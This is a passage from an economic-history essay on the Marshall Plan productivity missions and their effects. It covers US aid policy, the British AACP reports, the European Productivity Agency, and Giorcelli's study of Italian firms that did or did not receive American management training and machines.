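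Governments had political reasons for caution. In France and Italy, strong communist parties accused them of serving American interests, and many workers expected higher productivity to mean harder work and fewer jobs. Most governments wanted the technical knowledge but resisted American advice on cartels and trade unions. French interest still grew, and about three years into the Marshall Plan, some 60 French teams with a total of 700 members had visited the United States.

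### The dispute inside the ECA

Hoffman spoke often about productivity, but his agency spent little on it. In June 1949 a group of ECA officials complained that "everybody talks about productivity, but nobody has done much about it." The amount set aside for technical assistance rose from under $2 million in 1948 to $13 million in 1951 and $20 million in 1952.

The officials disagreed about why European productivity was low. Most of them, including the influential economist Richard Bissell, thought that European firms were inefficient because their markets were small and protected. Unlike a Belgian or Danish factory, an American one could buy specialised machines and spread the cost over millions of sales. They expected freer trade to bring European firms more customers and competitors, which would lead them to find better methods themselves. In this view, the ECA should concentrate on trade,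 financial policy and the overall pattern of investment.

A minority wanted to work directly with factories. They argued that managers might not know how to respond to a larger market, and that technical and economic aid could change how a firm made and sold its goods and dealt with its workers. In October 1949 a memorandum proposed modernising 75,000 European plants in three years, with $1.1 billion of American aid, $2.25 billion from the counterpart funds and $4.1 billion of other local capital. A second plan the next year reduced the American share to $500 million, but the ECA accepted neither. A former official recalled that Bissell eventually changed his mind, but too late to affect the agency's policy.

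Silberman's survey offered some support to each side. Hoover's British factory used twice as much labour as its American one to make what looked like the same vacuum cleaner. If American ownership gave the factory access to American methods, something else kept its productivity low, perhaps the size of its market. But one of its engineers asked Silberman to help him get information from the parent company on how to make a better motor, so some of the know-how had evidently not reached the British factory.

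The two approaches were compatible, since a larger market gives firms a reason to improve and a visit can show them how. Their supporters competed mainly for money and attention, and those who favored trade and financial policy usually won.

### The Benton and Moody amendments

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, strengthened the case for work at plant level. European governments had to divert resources to rearmament, and higher productivity looked like a cheap way to make up the loss. American officials also worried that the communist parties had kept their support in the 1951 elections in France and Italy. Many workers believed that earlier productivity drives had raised profits but not wages.

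In the Benton Amendment of 1951, Congress directed the administration to use aid to encourage private enterprise, competition and productivity, to discourage cartels and to strengthen non-communist trade unions. Congress reserved no money for this policy, and little changed.

The Moody Amendment of 1952 set aside $100 million of aid. Each country that received a share had to spend the matching counterpart funds on raising productivity. A government that might otherwise have built a dam with the money had to use it, for example, to lend to firms that wanted to modernise. Congress also wanted owners, workers and customers to share the gains.

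This last condition caused long arguments, because many European employers thought wages and prices were their own business. The Americans insisted on strict terms in France, Italy, West Germany and Belgium and accepted milder ones elsewhere. Danish firms that took loans, for example, had to promise to share any significant benefits through higher wages, lower prices or both. An American official noted that the countries keenest on the money, such as Denmark, needed it least, while France and Italy needed it most and were reluctant to take it.

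Eleven countries reached full agreements before the June 1953 deadline, four others received smaller sums, and Switzerland took nothing. The amendment and related technical programmes provided about $136 million over the following years.

### The European Productivity Agency

The Americans also wanted Europeans to take over the campaign. They asked that 8 percent of the Moody counterpart money, or roughly $8 million to $9 million, go to a new European Productivity Agency (EPA). The OEEC created the agency in March 1953, with all seventeen of its member countries as founders. The United States provided most of the money.

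The EPA worked with the national centres and ran projects in several countries at once. Its first projects mostly spread technical knowledge and American production techniques, a focus many European governments preferred. American officials thought management was the greater weakness, and the agency later promoted management education. It also ran programmes for trade unions and a development project in Sardinia. In its closing bulletin, the agency recalled conferences, consultants' visits and a stud bull that one farmer had obtained through it.

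The members never agreed on how much power the EPA should have. Some wanted it to lead the campaign across Europe, while others wanted it only to pass information between the national centres. The EPA closed in 1961, when the OEEC became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). American fears of European competition played a part in the decision.

### How many people went and what it cost

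Published totals for the visits differ mainly because they run to different dates. About 7,000 Europeans had gone to the United States by August 1952, nearly 19,000 by March 1957 and 24,000 in all. These totals are consistent, since about 220 people a month made the trip between the first two dates, and at that rate the total would have reached about 23,600 by the end of 1958.

About 70 percent of the visits took place after the summer of 1952, when the Marshall Plan had already ended. Giorcelli dates the programme from 1952 to 1958 and places all 24,000 visitors in those years. That cannot be right if 7,000 had gone by August 1952, and the British steel founders were in the United States in March 1949.

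The costs are harder to reconcile because the figures cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $60 million | Direct US spending on projects from 1948 to 1957, including study trips, American experts and technical information |
| About $100 million | The US share of the programme's total cost |
| About $136 million | Aid under the Moody Amendment and related technical programmes |
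| About $300 million | The total cost, two-thirds of which the United States did not pay |

The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Wasser and Dolfman give both the $60 million and the $300 million but do not explain the other $40 million of the American share, which may include administration and spending after 1957.

Giorcelli says the $300 million is in 2020 dollars, citing *Marshall Plan productivity assistance* (Silberman, Weiss and Dutz, 1996). It must be in the dollars of the time, because $300 million in 2020 dollars would have been less than $30 million then, under half of what the United States spent on projects alone.

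The programme's share of Marshall aid also depends on the definition. Direct project spending was $60 million, about 0.45 percent of the $13.3 billion, though some of it came after the plan had ended. Boel puts all American productivity and technical assistance programmes at less than 1.5 percent, or at most about $200 million. Giorcelli gives 1.5 percent for the full $300 million, which is 2.3 percent of Marshall aid. Her percentage may come from a larger base, since Wasser and Dolfman compare the $300 million with $19.4 billion of capital spending over the period, which gives 1.5 percent.

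## Did the missions change industry in Britain, France and other countries?

Firms that took part in the missions reported large gains, and officials who had run the programme said it played a significant part in Europe's recovery, even though it received only a small share of Marshall aid. But nobody at the time compared these firms with similar ones that had sent no one. A later statistical study of British industries found that having a mission report made no difference to productivity growth.

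### The favourable claims

The boldest claim came from Silberman and colleagues in 1996, nearly fifty years after the first tour. They wrote that productivity gains of 25 to 50 percent were common in firms after a study tour, simply because people had seen what was possible. According to Giorcelli's summary of their article, many firms raised productivity by 25 percent within a year of a team's return, with almost no new buildings or machines.

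A gain of that size is possible. Most of the British mass-production plants that Silberman toured in 1948 used at least 50 percent more labour per unit than American ones. A plant that used 50 percent more could raise output per worker by 25 percent and still close only half the gap.

France's productivity commission, which ran the national campaign, reported in 1958 that productivity across the country had grown by 1 percent a year from 1946 to 1951 and by 5 to 6 percent a year from 1952 to 1958. In 1957 it had forecast that French living standards could double within twelve to fifteen years if the programme and the modernisation of industry continued. That would take growth of 4.7 to 5.9 percent a year, so the commission expected the new pace to last.

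Giorcelli also studied reports by participating firms in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy. The firms estimated their gains from the programme at 5 to 10 percent a year. German reports described technical assistance as a necessary complement to economic aid, because it would help the country manage without further support from abroad.

Nearly all these judgments came from people with a stake in the answer. Crafts points out that Silberman had conceived and launched the programme. The French commission was reporting on its own campaign, and the firms had accepted trips, advice and sometimes loans. Hoffman had helped to found the AACP, which he called one of the Marshall Plan's most effective innovations. Wasser and Dolfman, who worked for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, quote a statement that the Bureau's efforts reached almost every plant in Western Europe. That is hard to believe,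 given the modest number of visitors and factory reports.

### Why the missing comparison matters

Suppose a French shoe factory sends its production manager to the United States in 1953 and makes 25 percent more shoes per hour of labour a year later. Over the same year, similar factories that sent nobody improve by 15 percent, because they too have steadier supplies of electricity and leather. The visit can explain at most 10 of the 25 percentage points. It may explain less, since a firm that sends its manager abroad is probably more ambitious than its neighbours and might have improved faster anyway.

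Silberman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had properly evaluated the visits against a control group of similar firms that did not take part. Their figure therefore measures how much some firms improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the visits.

The French figures have the same weakness on a larger scale. Growth sped up across Western Europe at about the same time. Giorcelli puts European productivity growth at 0.85 percent a year from 1948 to 1952 and 3 percent a year from 1952 to 1958, while American growth barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.5 percent. Over those years, factories gained new power supplies, trade between neighbouring countries grew, and the worst shortages ended. The missions may have contributed, but their effect cannot be separated from these other changes using a national average.

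The dates do not fit well either. The commission's period of slow growth runs to 1951, but France had already sent about 700 people to the United States by about then. Growth of 1 percent a year also looks low for a period of rapid rebuilding, so the figure probably exaggerates the later acceleration.

A better test needs firms that wanted to take part but could not. Researchers later found such firms in Italy. For Britain, the best available comparison is between whole industries.

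### What the British teams recommended

Britain sent the first missions and left the fullest record of what happened afterwards. According to Clark (1999), in *Institutional Stability in Management Practice and Industrial Relations*, the AACP's main conclusion was that Britain needed to invest more in mechanised production to keep raising labour productivity over the long term. The 66 teams also broadly agreed on the need for better handling of materials, more accurate cost accounts and longer production runs.

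One reason for longer runs is that machines spend less of their time being reset. Suppose a press makes 100 window fittings an hour but takes eight hours to reset for a new design. A run of 400 fittings takes 12 hours, or 33 an hour. A run of 8,000 takes 88 hours, or 91 an hour. The firm almost triples its hourly output without buying a faster press, provided it can sell 8,000 identical fittings. Good cost accounts help managers see the full cost of each small order.

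Most of the reports blamed management for the shortcomings they described. They found that British managers planned production poorly and made little effective use of work study, the systematic measurement of how workers do a job.

### Why British employers held back

The AACP had an American and a British section. Cripps left the British one to the Federation of British Industries, the British Employers' Confederation and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), so the people whose methods the teams criticised largely decided how to respond. Kipping, who ran the Federation, assured trade associations that the Americans would not interfere, and told them to aim for the lowest cost and treat output per hour of labour as secondary.

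Clark, who worked from the section's papers, argues that the section had good economic reasons for caution. Britain urgently needed exports, and installing new machinery would interrupt production. If a factory making 1,000 units a week closed for ten weeks to install machines that raised its weekly output to 1,300, it would then need about 33 weeks to make up the 10,000 units it had lost. A country that had nearly run out of dollars might reasonably refuse to wait, especially when many of the machines and materials would cost dollars.

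This argument was much stronger in 1948 than later. The factory in the example is ahead within a year of closing, and the AACP lasted four years. Yet a draft of its final report in 1952 still included the claim that more capital spending over those years would have reduced output and exports.

Employers also doubted that they could sell enough identical goods. Most British manufacturing plants had fewer than 500 workers, and only 60 had more than 5,000. They served a varied home market and scattered export markets, many of them in the sterling area, the group of mostly Commonwealth and colonial territories that held their reserves in pounds. The war had forced firms to standardise, but when it ended customers again asked for different designs. The section cited steel, metal window frames, gear-cutting equipment and cooker hobs as examples.

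Employers also feared that talks with unions over new systems of production would strengthen the unions inside the factory, a concern that had little to do with exports. The new systems would have required new agreements about who did which job. By September 1948 the British section had removed industrial relations from its agenda. For its planned conferences in Leicester and Nottingham, it preferred to show the best existing British practice, adapted to reflect American experience, rather than explain new systems in detail.

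The TUC was more favourable. Its leaders promoted the productivity drive and hoped it would encourage union membership and collective bargaining. But they complained that employers were investing too little and that the British section was aiming the findings at top managers while neglecting training for shop-floor workers. Using a figure from *The Times*, they warned that productivity might rise by only 2 to 3 percent a year without substantial new equipment. The TUC also distrusted the section's handling of work study and sent its own team to the United States to examine the subject.

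British industrial output rose by 25 percent between 1948 and 1951, to 45 percent above its 1938 level. Firms achieved this mainly with existing plant, full employment and a lot of overtime. Clark concludes that the recovery did not depend on the AACP's British section, so the rise in output is poor evidence that the missions worked.

### A statistical test of the British reports

Broadberry and Crafts (1996), in *British economic policy and industrial performance in the early post-war period*, compared productivity growth across British manufacturing industries. One of the things they took into account was whether an industry had been the subject of an AACP report. In simplified form, a regression of this kind estimates

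growth = a + b × report + the effect of other characteristics + an unexplained remainder

where "report" equals 1 for an industry with a report and 0 for one without. The number b is the extra growth associated with a report among industries that are otherwise alike. If b were 1, for example, industries with a report would have grown a percentage point faster each year than the others.

Broadberry and Crafts found no effect from the missions. This result deserves more weight than the firms' own claims because it uses industries without a report as a comparison group. The test is still imperfect, since industries applied to join the programme and those that did may have differed from those that didn't. If the keenest and best-run industries applied, the comparison should have overstated the missions' benefit, which makes the lack of an effect stronger evidence against them. If industries applied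 because they were in trouble, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The comparison group was also partly exposed to the missions, because some teams studied subjects, such as accounting, that concerned many industries.

The result is compatible with large gains in a few firms. Suppose the firms with a member on the team account for a tenth of their industry and raise their productivity by 25 percent. The industry's average then rises by about 2.5 percent, or half a percentage point a year over five years. An effect that small would be easy to miss among the other differences between industries. But the AACP also aimed to change the firms that sent no one, and the regression is strong evidence that it failed to do so.

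Crafts gives three explanations: many British managers believed American methods did not suit their conditions, workers had enough bargaining power to oppose changes, and weak competition allowed inefficient firms to survive. The missions could inform people about better methods but could not remove these obstacles.

### The dispute over British resistance

Historians agree that the AACP did not transform British industry but disagree about who was responsible. Gottwald began his research expecting to show that the AACP had been a turning point, but ended up blaming mainly the owner-managers of Britain's craft-based industries, who disliked pressure to adopt foreign ideas. The several American participants he interviewed all thought the AACP had succeeded, but he decided that their views were based more on enthusiasm than on evidence. He judged that a four-year programme could never have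 reversed a relative decline that had begun in the 1870s.

Jim Tomlinson, who has also written on the AACP's failure, puts more weight on the government's position. In Clark's summary of his work with Nick Tiratsoo, ministers cared about management and productivity but had to deal first with the shortage of foreign currency. Correlli Barnett is far harsher, accusing the Labour government of wasting Marshall aid on housing and debt repayment. He points out that Britain put about 9 percent of its national product into investment goods in 1950, against 19 percent in West Germany. The low investment is a serious point, but Britain spent none of its counterpart money on housing.

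Broadberry and Crafts put much of the blame on trade unions. Factories often had to deal with several unions at once, each protecting its own members' tasks, and this discouraged managers from acting on what the teams had seen. Clark disputes this, citing the employers' own records. According to the draft report of 1952, employers had met no significant inflexibility from labour in the previous four years. This is useful evidence because employers had good reason to complain about unions if they could. It is not conclusive, though, since managers who avoided changing their methods would not have found out how hard the unions would fight.

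Later studies found fault with both management and labour. Crafts (2017), in *The Postwar British Productivity Failure*, cites a review of 25 case studies from the 1970s, 23 of which found inefficient use of labour. Management failings contributed in 21 cases and restrictive labour practices in 14. A separate study of ten industries found that negotiations over staffing had delayed gains from new technology in six, including car making, brewing and tyres. These cases are too late to show why firms ignored the AACP reports, but they suggest that the obstacles were lasting and that management failings were more common than restrictive labour practices.

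Weak competition may explain why both problems lasted so long. A firm in a cartel or behind a high tariff could pass the cost of poor management or overstaffing on to its customers. In 1956 Parliament passed a law against restrictive agreements between firms, and Crafts cites research that found a significant rise in productivity growth as a result. If that is right, making firms compete raised productivity growth in a way that showing them American factories had not.

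Jonathan Zeitlin, who has studied British engineering firms, questions whether rejecting American methods was a failure. He argues that many engineers understood mass production well and had good reasons not to copy it in full. Their firms sold varied products in changing markets, where specialised machines would often not have paid for themselves. They borrowed the techniques that suited them and kept the ability to switch between products.

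Even Stephen Broadberry accepts part of Zeitlin's view. Clark (2000), reviewing *The Productivity Race*, notes that Broadberry treats a general move to high-volume production as unworkable just after the war, when Empire markets took about half of Britain's exports. Silberman's survey also fits this view, because he found little difference between the two countries in small-batch work.

Zeitlin's argument is strongest against long production runs and single-purpose machines, but the teams recommended more than these. A firm that made fifty kinds of gear cutter could still use fork-lift trucks, plan the flow of materials and keep proper cost accounts. Varied markets do not explain why so many firms neglected these cheaper improvements, or why other European countries with home markets no larger than Britain's later overtook Britain.

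### France, West Germany and Denmark

In 1950, income per person was 25 percent lower in France than in Britain and 38 percent lower in West Germany. By 1973 it was 7 percent higher in France and 9 percent higher in West Germany, according to Crafts. France and West Germany had more room to catch up, but he calculates that Britain still fell almost 20 percent short of the income it should have reached.

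The number of missions cannot explain why Britain and France fared differently, because by 1952 France had sent nearly as many teams as Britain, which had started sooner. Conditions at home must have made a large difference, either to how firms used the visits or to their growth in general.

In France, the government's modernisation planners backed the campaign early on. When Silberman returned for a longer survey of fifty or sixty French plants, he worked under Jean Monnet, the head of the planning office. He found French industrial leaders friendlier than British ones, and they took him from factory to factory.

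French trade unions were divided over the programme. The largest federation, the communist-led CGT, opposed it, while smaller non-communist federations took part. French firms could still adopt American ideas, but their managers often did so without the support of the CGT, which represented many of the workers whose jobs would change. French officials told the Americans that publicising the programme was too risky because the communists were so strong, and the newspapers printed almost nothing about it.

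Giorcelli thinks the programme succeeded largely because the Americans did not force their methods on anyone. Firms could choose which techniques to adopt and fit them to their own size, products and habits. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from firms describing their own success. British firms had the same freedom and often used it to change very little, so freedom to choose helped only where managers also had a reason to improve.

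West Germany was the clearest case of selective adoption. American mass production relied on specialised machines that workers could operate with little training, but German manufacturers caught up with Britain's productivity while training far more skilled workers. Crafts reports that the share of the labour force with at least intermediate qualifications rose from 15 percent in 1950 to 65 percent in the late 1970s in West Germany, and from 12 to 29 percent in Britain. *The Productivity Race* also credits German firms with keeping a skilled workforce and flexible production methods, which British firms failed to do.

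German unions were also easier for employers to deal with. They had reorganised by industry after the war, so a factory usually negotiated with one union, whereas a British factory might face several. A law of 1951 gave workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies. This arrangement was German and was not taken from American factories, where unions bargained over contracts and had no such seats. When Silberman visited in 1950, industrialists and union leaders agreed to support a productivity centre.

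Denmark had less use for American mass production because its firms and home market were small. Its employers and unions had bargained nationally since 1899, and no communist federation rivalled the main union federation. The idea of sharing the gains from higher productivity was therefore less threatening than in France, and Danish firms could accept American loans on mild conditions. This helps explain why Denmark welcomed the programme, but it doesn't show how much Danish firms gained.

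Historians of the wider campaign disagree about how much of the change was due to American influence, and Boel describes the main positions. Charles Maier sees the campaign as an attempt to take the politics out of economic conflict by making output grow fast enough that workers and owners would have less to fight over. Anthony Carew thinks this worked politically, because it strengthened moderates in the labour movement, but that unions gained little real influence over productivity policy. Alan Milward argues that European governments accepted American ideas about productivity only in the middle or late 1950s, to justify changes already under way. Matthias Kipping gives most of the credit for higher productivity to competition between European firms.

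Milward's and Kipping's accounts fit the economic evidence better, since growth differed so much between countries that had received similar advice. Carew's argument concerns the missions' effect on union leaders, who could become more willing to discuss productivity even if their factories' output never changed.

### What the European Productivity Agency achieved

The European Productivity Agency (EPA) took over the campaign in 1953. An American memorandum of 1954 described the programme's goal as "nothing less than the reshaping of the European economies", which meant turning cautious, protected businesses into expanding, competitive ones.

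Boel concludes that the EPA's overall impact is impossible to assess. Any effect on a factory's output was several steps removed from the agency's work and came alongside many other influences. His study deals mainly with what governments and other participants thought the agency had achieved, rather than how much it raised productivity.

He nevertheless rejects the view that the EPA was a total failure. No group of governments had previously set up an organisation to raise productivity in its member countries, and though others imitated the EPA, none was as active. It brought Europeans and Americans together outside military channels. It also attracted countries that had not taken part in the Marshall Plan, with Yugoslavia becoming associated with it in 1957 and Spain in 1958. Scholars have argued that it strongly influenced particular fields.

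Productivity centres spread well beyond Europe. Silberman helped to set up centres in Brazil, Chile, India, Israel and elsewhere. When the State Department opposed his plans for Japan, he arranged for a regional body in Tokyo with an Indian as its first director, which the department could not easily block.

After 1989 some people argued that Eastern Europe needed this kind of help more than large transfers of capital. Boel traces the argument partly to Silberman and to Alexander King, a former head of the EPA.

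## What does the Italian programme show about training and machines?

Italy provides the best evidence on what American training and machines did for European firms. Thousands of Italian firms applied for one or both in 1951, but a budget cut left most of them without help. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) compares the firms that received help with similar applicants that did not. Firms that received both training and machines gained the most. The benefits of training grew for at least fifteen years, while those of machines levelled off after about ten.

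### What the firms applied for

The US and Italian governments planned to test the programme in Lombardy, Veneto, Tuscany, Campania and Sicily before extending it to the whole country. It was open to manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees that were large enough for the law to require a balance sheet. 6,065 firms qualified. On average they had 48 employees and had been in business for twelve years.

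Between January and June 1951, 3,624 of these firms applied for management training, American machines or both. A committee of Italian and American specialists rejected only 30, mostly because the forms were incomplete or the firms wanted machines already on sale in Europe.

According to Giorcelli (2016), an earlier draft of the study, managers spent eight to twelve weeks in the United States and visited five or six firms. They worked alongside American managers for three days a week and attended classes and meetings for another three. They studied factory operations, production planning, staff training and marketing, largely following the TWI method. American experts then visited the Italian firms periodically for three years. The British missions, with their quick factory tours, were much less thorough.

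Firms that wanted machines could borrow at 5.5 percent, when the average interest rate in Italy was 9 percent. They had to spend the loan on American machines that were not yet sold in Europe. One such machine could wash and sterilise 200 bottles a minute, while a European one took three minutes to wash 50 and did not sterilise them. The average loan request came to less than 15 percent of the firm's capital stock. Firms that applied only for machines received no management training, but they did send engineers and technicians to the United States for four to seven weeks of technical training on the machines.

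### The budget cut

On 12 December 1951, after the committee had reviewed the applications, the United States cut the programme's budget, mainly because of the Korean War. The remaining money covered only one province in each region: Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo. Applicants in the other 35 provinces received nothing, and the programme never expanded.

The table shows how the cut divided the 3,594 accepted applicants, based on figures from Giorcelli.

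| Help requested | Applicants in the five chosen provinces | Applicants in other provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 146 | 658 |
| Machines only | 233 | 945 |
| Both | 386 | 1,226 |
| Total | 765 | 2,829 |

### How the comparison works

Giorcelli used difference-in-differences, which compares the growth of trained and untrained firms. Suppose woollen mills in the neighbouring provinces of Vicenza and Padua both applied for training, but only the Vicenza manager went. Five years after the trip, the Vicenza mill's sales have grown by 80 percent and the Padua mill's by 50 percent. The estimated effect of training is then 20 percent (1.80 ÷ 1.50 = 1.20). Since both mills had applied, greater ambition should not explain the difference.

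Giorcelli tracked the firms' balance sheets from five years before the programme to fifteen years after it. Firms in the chosen provinces received help between 1952 and 1958, in the order they had applied. She assumed that a comparison firm would have received help in the same year as the firms that had applied at the same time.

The comparison gives the causal effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Firms could not have moved to a favoured province, because they applied before anyone knew of the cut. But officials did not choose the provinces at random. They said they wanted provinces that were economically average for their region.

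In *How to Export Home-Grown Prosperity*, a report in *Time* magazine, Robert Christopher writes that two American officials had the idea of a trial in Vicenza in July 1952, and that the province was ideal because it was relatively prosperous and full of small and medium-sized businesses. If officials preferred provinces with good prospects, firms there might have done better than others even without the programme.

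The data show little sign of this. From 1946 to 1951, sales, employment, assets and productivity grew at similar rates among applicants in the chosen provinces and elsewhere. The chosen provinces also resembled their neighbours in war damage, strikes, population and number of firms. The later effects were similar across the country. After fifteen years, training had raised productivity by 45 percent in Sicily and 54 percent in Lombardy, which a boom in one province could not explain. But with only five chosen provinces, the results are probably less precise than the published margins of error suggest.

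The programme could also have distorted the comparison by taking customers away from firms that received no help. Giorcelli repeated the calculation without the firms closest to participants and found similar effects.

### The effects over fifteen years

The table shows, in percent, how far firms that received help moved ahead of similar applicants that did not. The figures are converted from the logarithms in Giorcelli's appendix.

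| Help received | Outcome | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Sales | 7 | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| | Employment | 1 | 7 | 23 | 37 |
| | Productivity | 16 | 24 | 35 | 51 |
| Machines only | Sales | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| | Employment | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| | Productivity | 2 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Both | Sales | 9 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| | Employment | 4 | 20 | 45 | 67 |
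| | Productivity | 22 | 41 | 65 | 91 |

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to labour and capital. Giorcelli measures output as value added, a firm's income minus the cost of its materials. A firm with 50 percent higher TFP produces 50 percent more value added with the same workers and equipment. Her main estimates for training are slightly lower than those in the table, at 15 percent after one year and 49.3 percent after fifteen.

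Training also helped firms stay in business. In *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, a summary for Microeconomic Insights, Giorcelli reports that 90 percent of the trained firms were still operating after fifteen years, compared with 68 percent of similar applicants. At any given time, a trained firm's risk of closing was 29 percent of a comparison firm's. The figure was 41 percent for firms that received only machines and 16 percent for those that received both. The table above probably understates the gains because it covers only firms that survived all fifteen years, and more of the weaker comparison firms closed.

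However, the productivity figures look too high given the figures for sales and employment. In firms that received both training and machines, sales rose by 58 percent and employment by 67 percent, so sales per worker fell by about 5 percent. For TFP to rise by 91 percent, value added per worker would have had to nearly double, unless capital per worker fell. Value added would then have had to rise from 44 percent of sales, the 1951 average for eligible firms in Lombardy, to almost 90 percent, leaving very little to pay for materials. The problem is milder for firms that received only training, where sales per worker rose by about 3 percent.

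Higher prices could also make a firm look more productive, because balance sheets record money rather than physical output. Giorcelli estimates that participants' prices rose only slightly relative to their costs. Adjusting for this lowers training's fifteen-year productivity gain to 46 percent. The evidence that firms grew and survived is therefore stronger than the exact productivity figures, especially for the group that received both training and machines.

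### Why the gains from training grew

Most trained firms quickly changed how they worked. According to the American experts who visited them, 65 percent were maintaining their machines regularly after one year and 87 percent after three. The share that managed sales and orders systematically rose from 75 to 95 percent. Firms also trained their workers, improved safety, researched their markets and advertised. More than 90 percent adopted the new practices within three years and still used them after fifteen, according to Microeconomic Insights.

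Better management then made it easier for firms to expand. A firm whose machines broke down less often and whose orders went out on time could earn more and borrow more easily. With that money, it could open another plant and hire professional managers, who could apply the new methods there too. In her 2016 draft, Giorcelli estimated that training raised investment rates by 43.5 percent and capital per worker by 24.4 percent over fifteen years. Trained firms were also 29.1 percent more likely to hire managers with a college degree.

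Investment explains the growth in sales and jobs more easily than the growth in TFP, because the TFP measure already accounts for the extra capital. Investment could still have raised TFP if the new equipment was better than the old or if managers used it better.

Exports were another source of growth. After fifteen years, training had made firms 29 percentage points more likely to export, compared with 5 points for machines alone. But trained firms that never started exporting became 35 percent more productive than similar applicants, so exports cannot account for the whole effect.

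### Why the gains from machines levelled off

A machine gives a firm a one-time improvement and eventually wears out. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* (UCLA Economics) gives ten years as a plausible lifespan and suggests that Italian firms lacked the know-how to repair foreign equipment. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown how many machines failed, and the technicians' trips should have helped with simple repairs. Alternatively, comparison firms may have caught up by buying similar machines once these became available in Europe.

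Giorcelli's tables show that firms with better machines were still 11 percent more productive after fifteen years than those outside the programme, although they had stopped pulling further ahead. This contradicts her summary, where she writes that they ended up no better off. Machines alone helped larger firms slightly more. Giorcelli suggests that firms starting further behind could not make full use of advanced equipment.

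Firms chose which help to request, so the results do not prove that those that chose machines would have done better with training. Firms that wanted only machines were older on average (15.6 years, compared with 10.9 for those that wanted only training) and more often had family members as managers. Giorcelli adjusted for differences she could measure, but the groups may also have differed in ambition or in what they most needed.

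### What complementarity means

Training and machines are complementary if each is worth more to a firm that also has the other. A fast bottle-washing machine is of little use if bottles arrive late or nobody maintains it. A manager's skill at planning production is worth more when the machines can keep up.

Training alone raised productivity to 1.51 times the comparison level, and machines alone raised it to 1.11 times. If the two kinds of help worked independently, their effects would multiply, and firms that received both would have reached about 1.68 times the comparison level. They reached 1.91 times, about 14 percent higher. Giorcelli's main estimate of this extra gain is 12.1 percent.

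The extra gain is much less certain than the benefit of training. Her statistical test strongly rejects the hypothesis that the two effects simply add up. But if the errors in the table's three estimates are independent, the extra gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 31 percent. The extra gain is 13 percent for employment but only 4 percent for sales, and there is none for survival. If the effects on survival were independent, firms with both kinds of help would have had 12 percent of the comparison firms' risk of closing, but they had 16 percent.

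### The Vicenza pilot plants

According to the *Time* report, American advisers worked in five factories in Vicenza from October 1952. The factories made goods such as motorcycles, pumps, farm equipment, woollen cloth and medicines. Officials chose plants that had up to 500 workers and good labour relations, and that could at least double their output and still sell it. The unions feared job losses, so each firm promised to share any increase in earnings, hold regular talks with workers and dismiss nobody because of higher productivity.

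An Italian trainer, usually an engineer, first spent about three months teaching supervisors how to deal with workers and new ideas. At the Ceccato factory, women refused to wear plain safety caps. The trainer suggested they elect a committee to explain why. The committee designed a cap that the women liked, and the company bought it.

Two American experts then studied how the factory handled materials, kept records and organised production, while Italian engineers worked beside them to learn the job. At the Laverda foundry, an American changed the metal mixture and the casting sand. He also ended a feud between the old foundry boss and a young technical graduate by putting the older man in charge of the workers and the younger one in charge of records and quality. The castings improved, and output rose by 30 percent without new investment.

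American officials estimated that production and sales in the five plants rose by 23 percent and wages by 10 percent. By their figures, employment also rose by 23 percent, from 1,385 to 1,707, so output per worker hardly changed. Sales per worker also changed little in Giorcelli's trained firms. If the officials measured production in money, physical output may have grown by more than 23 percent, because some prices fell. Ceccato, for example, cut the price of its motorcycle from 180,000 to 150,000 lire.

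The pilot shows what the advice involved but not how much it achieved. Christopher gives no figures for similar factories without advisers, and officials had picked plants that were ready to expand. The five plants also averaged 277 workers, so at least one was too large for the programme that Giorcelli studied.

### Italian firms and their American hosts

In her later paper on the programme, Giorcelli asked whether trained Italian firms caught up with the American firms that their managers had visited. She compared 2,638 American hosts with 532 Italian firms, of which 146 received only training and 386 received both training and machines. She treats the results as correlations because the hosts were not chosen at random.

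Her main finding is that Italian firms' productivity rose by 7.8 percent relative to that of their American hosts. The abstract describes this as faster growth over ten years, but the conclusion calls it a reduction in the gap of 7.8 percent per year. In the tables, the estimate is 0.075, which converts to 7.8 percent. It compares the Italian firms' average position after the programme with that before it, so it is not an annual rate. At 7.8 percent a year, Italian firms would have more than doubled their productivity relative to the Americans in ten years.

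The starting gap was also much larger than the paper suggests. It puts the American hosts 52 percent ahead in 1951, apparently by dividing an average score of 4.09 by one of 2.69. But these scores are logarithms, so the difference of 1.40 means the Americans were about four times as productive. A relative gain of 0.075 would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap.

Other details make the result hard to rely on. The table lists 7,980 observations, which is exactly fifteen years of data for 532 firms, so none are left for the American firms. Giorcelli says that adding Italian applicants that received no training hardly changed the result, but the table she cites contains a different test. The 2019 study is much stronger evidence because it compares Italian firms with others that had wanted the same help.

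### How far the results apply to a whole economy

The trained firms already had skilled workers, machines, suppliers and customers, and their managers learned to organise these better. The study therefore cannot show that a few months of training would restore an industry that had lost its skilled workers.

Research on China suggests that know-how can also have lasting effects in large new plants. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* covers 156 industrial projects that the Soviet Union supported in the 1950s. Some received advanced machinery, and others also received training for engineers and supervisors. Giorcelli and Li found that the transfer of know-how had permanent effects, though here too the teachers came from an outside economy.

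After fifteen years, training had raised productivity by 55 percent in Italian firms that began with fewer than 30 employees and by 35 percent in those with 100 or more. The largest firms gained the most in the first year, perhaps because they could introduce new methods more easily. The study provides no direct evidence on companies with thousands of workers, which employed many of the people in industries such as steel and cars.

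The estimates also apply only to firms that wanted help. About 40 percent of eligible firms did not apply. These firms were less productive and averaged 32 employees, compared with 59 for applicants. Two-thirds had family members as managers, compared with about a quarter of applicants. The firms that did not apply may have had more to learn, but they were probably less willing to change.

A single firm can also expand by taking customers from its rivals, but all firms cannot do this at once. For each trained firm in the same industry within five kilometres, a firm outside the programme had about 3 percent lower sales and 2 percent lower productivity. These effects are small, imprecise and absent at longer distances, so most of the participants' gains probably did not come from their neighbours. But the losses could add up in a town with many firms in the same trade.

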